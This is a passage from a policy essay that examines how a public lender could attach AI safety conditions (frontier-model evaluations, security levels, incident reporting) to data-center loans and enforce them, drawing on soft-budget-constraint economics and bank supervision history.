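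The lender has to ask for this agreement early. OpenAI has already agreed to lease computing at the Ohio campus for 20 years and has no obvious reason to accept new terms now. A public lender could make OpenAI's signature a condition precedent to the first draw, but that would work only if SB Energy needed the public money and OpenAI needed SB Energy to receive it.

The agreement should cover the developer's frontier models wherever it trains them. Otherwise the company could train a model elsewhere and use the publicly financed site only to serve customers. The security term in Biden's order on federal land was a partial version of this rule. To spare ordinary customers, the agreement could apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's law.

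Flow-down clauses suit data center loans much better than loans to utilities, because a utility can't tell which part of a grid-wide loan serves which customer. They are more realistic for a power plant with a long contract to supply one data center. Even then, each company in the chain would want to be paid for accepting the clause.

The penalty also needs to fall on the company responsible. If OpenAI missed a test and the interest on SB Energy's loan rose as a result, SB Energy would pay for OpenAI's mistake. To prevent this, the lease could add the extra interest to OpenAI's rent. Ending the lease would be a poor remedy, because an empty data center could leave SB Energy unable to repay the government.

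### A sample term sheet

The following terms would fit on one page. They use the $10 billion loan from the earlier example, with a public rate of 6 percent and a private rate of 9 percent.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Loan | $10 billion for ten years at 6 percent, with quarterly draws for the first four years |
| Who must comply | The borrower and its affiliates, or a developer that rents from the borrower, through a direct agreement |
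| Evaluations | Test each frontier model before release or wide internal use, and answer the evaluators' criticisms in writing |
| Access | Admit evaluators that the lender chooses, and let the lender read their unredacted reports |
| Security | Reach Security Level 3 within 18 months, keep an inventory of all weights and undergo a yearly audit |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours of discovery, keep logs for two years and carry out repair plans |
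| Certificates | The chief executive certifies compliance before each draw and every quarter after the draws end |
| Costs | The borrower pays the evaluators and auditors, up to $20 million a year |
| Duration | The safety terms last five years, even if the borrower repays early |

The lender would also need penalties stronger than a warning letter but milder than demanding early repayment of the $10 billion loan. It could, for example, raise the interest rate, and each quarter-point increase would cost the borrower $25 million a year.

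| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A missed deadline | No draws until the borrower complies |
| Still not repaired after 30 days | Interest rises by 0.25 points, or $25 million a year |
| Still not repaired after 90 days | The increase doubles to 0.5 points, or $50 million a year |
| Still not repaired after 180 days | The increase doubles again to 1 point, or $100 million a year |
| Deliberately stopping tests or security work | Interest rises by 2 points at once, or $200 million a year |
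| Hiding an incident, knowingly certifying something false, or shutting out evaluators for 90 days | Event of default |

The gradual increases suit a company that falls behind by accident, but they are too small to deter one that deliberately stops its safety work. Suppose the developer skipped all of that work, which cost $150 million a year in the earlier example, and the lender treated this as an ordinary delay. The extra interest would be about $67 million in the first year, so the developer would still save about $83 million. The immediate 2-point increase removes that saving.

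Even a 2-point increase in the interest rate would deter cheating only if the lender usually caught it. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $100 million a year, less than the $150 million saved. The developer would lose money by cheating only if the chance were above 75 percent. The main reason to spend heavily on evaluators and logs is to raise that chance, because a larger penalty could lead the developer to leave the loan. The loan saves the developer $300 million a year before safety costs, so an increase of more than 3 points would make it cheaper to refinance privately, unless the loan charged a fee for leaving early.

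These penalties are many times larger than those in sustainability-linked loans, but they share the flaw that the lender earns more when the borrower fails to meet the conditions. The contract could send the extra interest to a fund for independent AI testing, so the loan office gains nothing from a breach.

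## Would a government enforce the terms against a developer it depends on?

A government probably wouldn't declare a default against a developer whose models its own agencies use. If a default bankrupted the company, the government would lose money and a supplier, so both sides would expect a waiver. The government is more likely to impose penalties that do itself little harm. Experience with bank supervision suggests that officials act sooner when their decisions are public, and that automatic rules help only if they take effect early.

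### Why both sides expect a waiver

Suppose a developer has borrowed $10 billion from the government. It skips its required safety tests but makes every payment on time. If the lender declares a default and demands immediate repayment, the developer may go bankrupt, turning a healthy loan into a large public loss. The officials who approved the loan would have to explain the loss to Congress, and agencies that use the developer's models would have to find another supplier. But the untested model may never cause harm, or may cause it after those officials have left.

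The lender has a conflict of interest because its main job is to get the loan repaid, and enforcing the safety terms could put repayment at risk. The developer knows this, so it has little reason to fear that the lender will declare a default if it breaches those terms.

Economists have studied a similar problem, called the soft budget constraint, since the 1970s. The Hungarian economist János Kornai saw that state-owned firms in socialist economies kept losing money because they expected the state to cover their losses. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 2014) objects to limiting the idea to such firms. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives two American examples, the rescues of the savings and loan industry and of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

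*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares the soft budget constraint with other commitment problems, in which someone would benefit from making a firm threat or promise but will later have a reason not to follow through.

### Why lenders keep funding bad projects

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) contains the best-known model of the problem. An entrepreneur knows whether her project will be quick or slow, but the bank finds out only after lending her money. A quick project needs one loan and makes a profit, while a slow one needs a second loan and loses money overall.

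Suppose each loan is $1 billion, and a finished slow project brings the bank $1.5 billion on average. The entrepreneur gains $100 million in reputation and other private benefits if she finishes, and loses $100 million if she has to stop halfway.

| What happens to the slow project | Bank | Entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|
| She never applies for a loan | 0 | 0 |
| The bank lends once, then stops | −$1 billion | −$100 million |
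| The bank lends twice and she finishes | −$500 million | +$100 million |

The bank would prefer never to have lent. But once the first $1 billion is gone, lending another $1 billion brings in $1.5 billion, which cuts its loss from $1 billion to $500 million. The entrepreneur applies only because she expects the second loan.

Threatening the entrepreneur with prison might not work either. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that such threats are not very believable if the bank needs her to finish the project. A government would have the same difficulty threatening an AI developer's managers and researchers if it wanted the developer's next model.

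Maskin and Xu show that a government lender has an even softer budget constraint if it cares about jobs as well as profit. Suppose the finished project would bring in only $900 million. A bank would refuse the second loan because it would lose another $100 million. A government that valued the jobs at $300 million would make the loan. It would do the same if it valued the military uses of a finished AI model at $300 million.

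Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to split the lending between two banks, so that the entrepreneur has to get her second loan from a bank that didn't make the first. The second bank can't see how carefully the first has supervised the project, and it takes a share of the proceeds. The first bank therefore has less reason to supervise, and the finished project is worth less. If its value falls below $1 billion, nobody will make the second loan, and entrepreneurs with slow projects stop applying. But good projects that take a long time also struggle to get money.

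A public lender could copy this by limiting its own loan and requiring the developer to raise any further money privately. That would help with financial discipline but probably not with safety. Private lenders gain little from safety tests and might even press the public lender to waive them to protect their own loans.

### When enforcement is the lender's best choice

The safety problem differs from Dewatripont and Maskin's because the developer can be profitable and still break its promises. In the following example, a year of safety work costs the developer $150 million, and skipping it causes $400 million of expected harm to the public. A default would cost the government $2 billion in unpaid debt and $1 billion in disruption to its agencies. The government finds out about the breach immediately.

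| What happens | Cost to the government and public | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does the safety work | None | $150 million |
| It skips the work and the lender waives the breach | $400 million | None |
| It skips the work and the lender declares a default | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| It skips the work and the lender charges extra interest until it resumes | $20 million | $160 million |

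If default is the only penalty, the lender will choose a waiver, because a waiver costs $400 million and a default costs $3 billion. The developer expects this and skips the work. If the lender could commit itself to declaring a default, the developer would do the work and nobody would have to pay the $3 billion.

Extra interest solves the problem in this example. An extra 2 percentage points costs the developer $200 million a year, so the developer does better by resuming the work. The table assumes that the developer gives in after about 18 days, when it has paid $10 million in extra interest, and that the dispute costs the lender $20 million. The lender would rather spend $20 million than accept $400 million of harm, so the developer expects it to act and does the work from the start.

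More generally, the lender should enforce a term when:

Cost of enforcing < harm prevented + value of deterring later breaches

Declaring a default would be worthwhile here only if deterring later breaches by this developer and others were worth more than $2.6 billion. That is possible if many developers borrow, but unlikely if only two or three do.

The officials who decide may also care less about the harm than the public does. If they gave the harm a tenth of its real weight, they would treat the $400 million as $40 million. They would still enforce a penalty that cost the government $20 million. But if a public dispute embarrassed them as much as losing another $50 million, they would waive the breach. A penalty therefore needs to cause the officials little embarrassment as well as cost the government little.

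### How much does the government depend on AI developers?

The US military already uses frontier models for some very sensitive work. According to the Open Markets Institute, its Maven system uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, and the military appears to have used generative AI increasingly in the Iran War. The institute thinks the models make too many mistakes for such work. It cites wargames by US Army War College strategists, who concluded that commanders relied too much on AI output that was often badly flawed. But even if the military is unwise to rely on a model, losing it would still be disruptive, at least in the short run.

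Officials would also worry about harming the economy. OpenAI's deals include $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to Myers West's June 2026 Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*. A default by OpenAI would hurt its suppliers and their shareholders. Myers West estimates that a $1 trillion fall in share prices could cut consumer spending by about $35 billion. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in November 2025 that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession".

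A government might lose less than it expects if a developer it depends on went bankrupt. The Open Markets Institute notes that OpenAI had only about 4,000 employees, while General Motors had 242,000 in 2008. The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) argues that in a bankruptcy the shareholders would lose their money but the data centers and intellectual property would still exist. However, the developer's best researchers could leave within weeks.

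The government could also make itself less dependent by buying from at least two developers and getting a contractual right to keep using a model while its developer is in default. If this cut the cost of disruption in the example from $1 billion to $100 million, a default would still cost $2.1 billion. Default would therefore remain a poor threat, and the lender would need smaller penalties too.

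Competition with China gives officials another reason to waive terms. American politicians have already cited this competition to argue against state AI laws, and a developer could say that a missed test matters less than falling behind China. This argument works much better against evaluations that delay a release than against security requirements. Stolen model weights could help China directly, so a government worried about China has a strong reason to enforce security terms, and its threats to enforce them will probably be more credible than its threats over testing.

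A change of administration could make enforcement stricter or weaker. New officials are less embarrassed by a default on a loan their predecessors made, but they may not care about its safety terms. Trump revoked Biden's terms for AI data centers on federal land before anyone had signed a lease. Enforcement could also depend on a developer's political connections. The American Prospect alleges that regulators let several cryptocurrency firms off after the firms put large sums into the Trump family's crypto businesses. If developers expect similar treatment, they may spend more on winning political favor than on complying with the loan.

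### Automatic penalties and terms fixed in law

Bank supervisors have a similar problem, because closing a bank is costly and embarrassing. In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* reviewed 72 cases in which regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks. It found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. The strongest measures usually improved the banks' condition, but regulators used them inconsistently.

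Congress responded that year by taking away some of regulators' discretion. Under *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, regulators "shall" take prompt corrective action when a bank gets into trouble. They must sort banks into five categories by capital, which absorbs losses, and take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital shrinks.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of the rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that more than 300 banks failed, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the government's deposit insurance fund. Every bank that failed after going through the process caused a loss to the fund. These losses were about the same share of the banks' assets as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through it.

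That comparison somewhat understates how well the rules worked because it leaves out banks that went through the process and survived. Regulators also told GAO that the process encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But GAO convincingly attributes the losses to the rules taking effect too late, since a bank's capital usually falls only after its loans or management have gone wrong.

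Regulators could have acted earlier on their own judgment, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last few days before the bank failed or the mandatory process began. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year.

An AI loan should therefore have penalties that start at the first missed test or refused inspection. Waiting until a model has caused harm would repeat the banking mistake. If extra interest starts automatically after 30 days, officials can stop it only by signing a waiver, which is more visible than doing nothing. The penalty must also be much larger than those in sustainability-linked loans.

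Congress could write the triggers into the loan statute, which would make them harder to remove than the milestones in Intel's grant. The statute would need clear wording and a narrow waiver rule, because DOE found a way around the legal ban on subordination during Solyndra's restructuring. The statute should set the penalty for skipping a test but let evaluators choose the tests.

### Making breaches public

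Publishing breaches could help because officials would have to defend doing nothing. In 1989, Congress required bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders, most of which had previously been secret. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) compared orders from before and after the change and found that regulators issued more orders and stepped in sooner after it.

The effect was stronger where more people read local newspapers. In these places, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue orders than before and acted 31 percent faster, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. This suggests they were worried about their reputations. The other banking reforms Congress passed at the same time don't explain the difference as well, since they applied everywhere.

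But the orders became 46 percent longer, contained more standard legal wording and required another 5.5 years of education to read. Regulators also relied more on signs of trouble that were already public. Relying on these signs would be a serious weakness in AI safety, where much of the important evidence is inside the company. An independent monitor would need access to that evidence and the right to publish a plain summary without the lender's approval.

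Publication also hurt the banks. Those that received an order were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than under the old system, and failed nearly nine months sooner, which Kleymenova and Tomy attribute to depositors withdrawing their money. Some of these banks might have failed anyway, and closing them sooner may have been good for the insurance fund. But an AI developer's customers and lenders could react as the depositors did. The monitor might therefore give the developer a short time to fix minor breaches before publishing them, but publish at once if the developer had lied.

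### Deposits and outside enforcers

A lender could require the developer to put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it only when certain conditions are met. The evidence from public lending that this would help is mostly indirect. DOE limited its losses at Fisker and Abound because it still had much of each loan left to pay out when the companies missed their targets. An escrow account would give a lender some of the same protection after it had paid out the whole loan.

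Suppose the developer deposits $300 million and gets back $60 million after each of five years of safe conduct. In the last year, only $60 million is left, so the developer could skip $150 million of safety work, forfeit the deposit, and still gain $90 million. It would be better to hold $200 million until the end of the fifth year and make the developer refill the account after any penalty. If the developer borrows at 9 percent and the account earns 4 percent, keeping $200 million there costs it $10 million a year.

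Even with escrow, the lender and borrower can normally agree to release the money early, much as the Commerce Department did with Intel's grant. The escrow agreement should therefore also require another public body's consent to early release.

A body outside the lending agency could decide whether the developer has broken the terms. It would be less embarrassed by a default because it wouldn't have approved the loan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was independent of the lender in this way at the Vogtle nuclear plant. The outside body would need the power to decide, because a lender can override advice. The Department of Energy went ahead with Solyndra's restructuring even though the Treasury's lawyers disagreed with its legal reasoning.

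Even an outside enforcer may hesitate when enforcement would harm people other than the developer. Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2014) found in *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* that severe actions against banks serving a single local market temporarily slowed income growth, reduced the number of businesses and raised unemployment in that market. Whoever enforced the terms against an AI developer would face pressure from the agencies and companies that used its models.

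Bank supervision also shows that giving another body a duty to act isn't enough. The 1991 law applies to the regulators and to the government's deposit insurer, which has to pay when a bank fails. Bank failures were still very expensive. No equivalent body pays when an untested AI model causes harm, so an AI enforcer would have even less at stake.

### Does lending encourage reckless AI development?

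Some critics think the government shouldn't lend to AI developers at all. A cheap loan makes it easier to build large data centers and train more capable models, so a government that lends to improve safety may also speed up the development it is worried about. In the earlier $10 billion example, the developer would have $150 million a year left after paying for the safety work, and it could spend that money on computing.

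That would make almost no difference to a company with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's. The effect would be much larger if the loan paid for a data center that private lenders had refused to finance. The government might also come to want the developer to grow faster, because a more profitable developer is more likely to repay.

Public support can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose an expansion gives a developer an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $12 billion.

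Expected result without support = 0.5 × $10 billion − 0.5 × $12 billion = −$1 billion

Expected result if the government covers $8 billion of the loss = 0.5 × $10 billion − 0.5 × $4 billion = $3 billion

A developer that expects the government to rescue it may go ahead with an expansion even if it is a bad investment overall. The Open Markets Institute argues that each bailout makes this problem worse, because companies see that the government has helped before. It also thinks the largest companies benefit most, since they have the most influence.

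Myers West, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, told the Senate on the institute's behalf that a bailout of the AI industry has arguably begun. She counts help with exports, federal land for data centers, and the loan for Constellation's reactor as part of it. These measures shift some of the industry's costs or risks to the public, though they are quite different from rescuing a failing company. She wants Congress to investigate this support and stop it.

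Critics on the left also worry about hidden support. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute describes "covert" bailouts, in which the government relaxes a rule to help a struggling industry, for example by letting airlines merge when competition policy would normally forbid it. Waiving a safety term could work in much the same way, since it might save a developer $150 million a year without appearing in any budget.

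Travis Fisher, energy policy director at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to DOE's planned reactor loans for a different reason. He thinks the executive branch shouldn't be so involved in the electricity industry, the Associated Press reported. He predicted that the next administration would use the same powers to favor other kinds of energy, and said companies should build the plants "that pass the market test". Fisher was not discussing AI safety, but his argument applies to it, because a government that can require safety tests as a loan condition can later require something else, such as political loyalty.

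Instead of the loans, Fisher wants the government to remove barriers and let companies compete, while the Open Markets Institute wants stricter rules for technology companies and direct help for workers and consumers if the industry crashes.

### If support is coming anyway

The best reply to these critics is that governments already support the AI industry and will probably continue. If the government would lend anyway, the public is better off getting some safety work in return. This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the conditions have little effect on whether the government lends.

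Suppose a loan would do $1 billion of harm by encouraging risky development, and enforced safety terms would prevent $300 million of that harm. The loan has an 80 percent chance of going ahead without the terms and a 90 percent chance with them, because more politicians are willing to vote for a loan that includes them.

| Type of loan | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| No safety terms | 0.8 × $1 billion = $800 million |
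| Safety terms, always enforced | 0.9 × $700 million = $630 million |
| Safety terms, enforced a third of the time | 0.9 × $900 million = $810 million |

The terms are worth having if the government always enforces them. But if it enforces them less than about 37 percent of the time, the public would be better off without them, because their main effect is then to make the loan easier to approve. If the terms didn't affect the chance of a loan, even weak ones would do some good.

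The reply would also fail if the conditions shifted government support to forms without safety terms. A developer that disliked the loan terms could lobby for tax breaks or faster permits instead. The reply would fail too if Congress treated the loan conditions as a substitute for a law it would otherwise have passed.

### Loan conditions or binding law?

A law can cover every frontier developer, including rich ones that don't need a public loan. Developers can't escape it by repaying a loan early, and the government doesn't have to subsidize their growth to make them comply. Fining a developer also doesn't put a government loan at risk unless the fine is large enough to threaten the company.

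Law doesn't remove the problem of dependence, though. The bank regulators in GAO's 1991 review had legal powers but still used them too gently in about half the cases. A government that needed a developer's models for its military might also go easy on it, whether the developer had broken a law or a loan agreement.

Loans with safety conditions can still supplement a law, for example by helping to pay for expensive security. They are a poor substitute for a law, because a company can choose not to borrow, and the lender can choose not to enforce the terms. A legislature could let state attorneys general enforce the law as well, so that a federal department that depended on a developer couldn't excuse that developer on its own.
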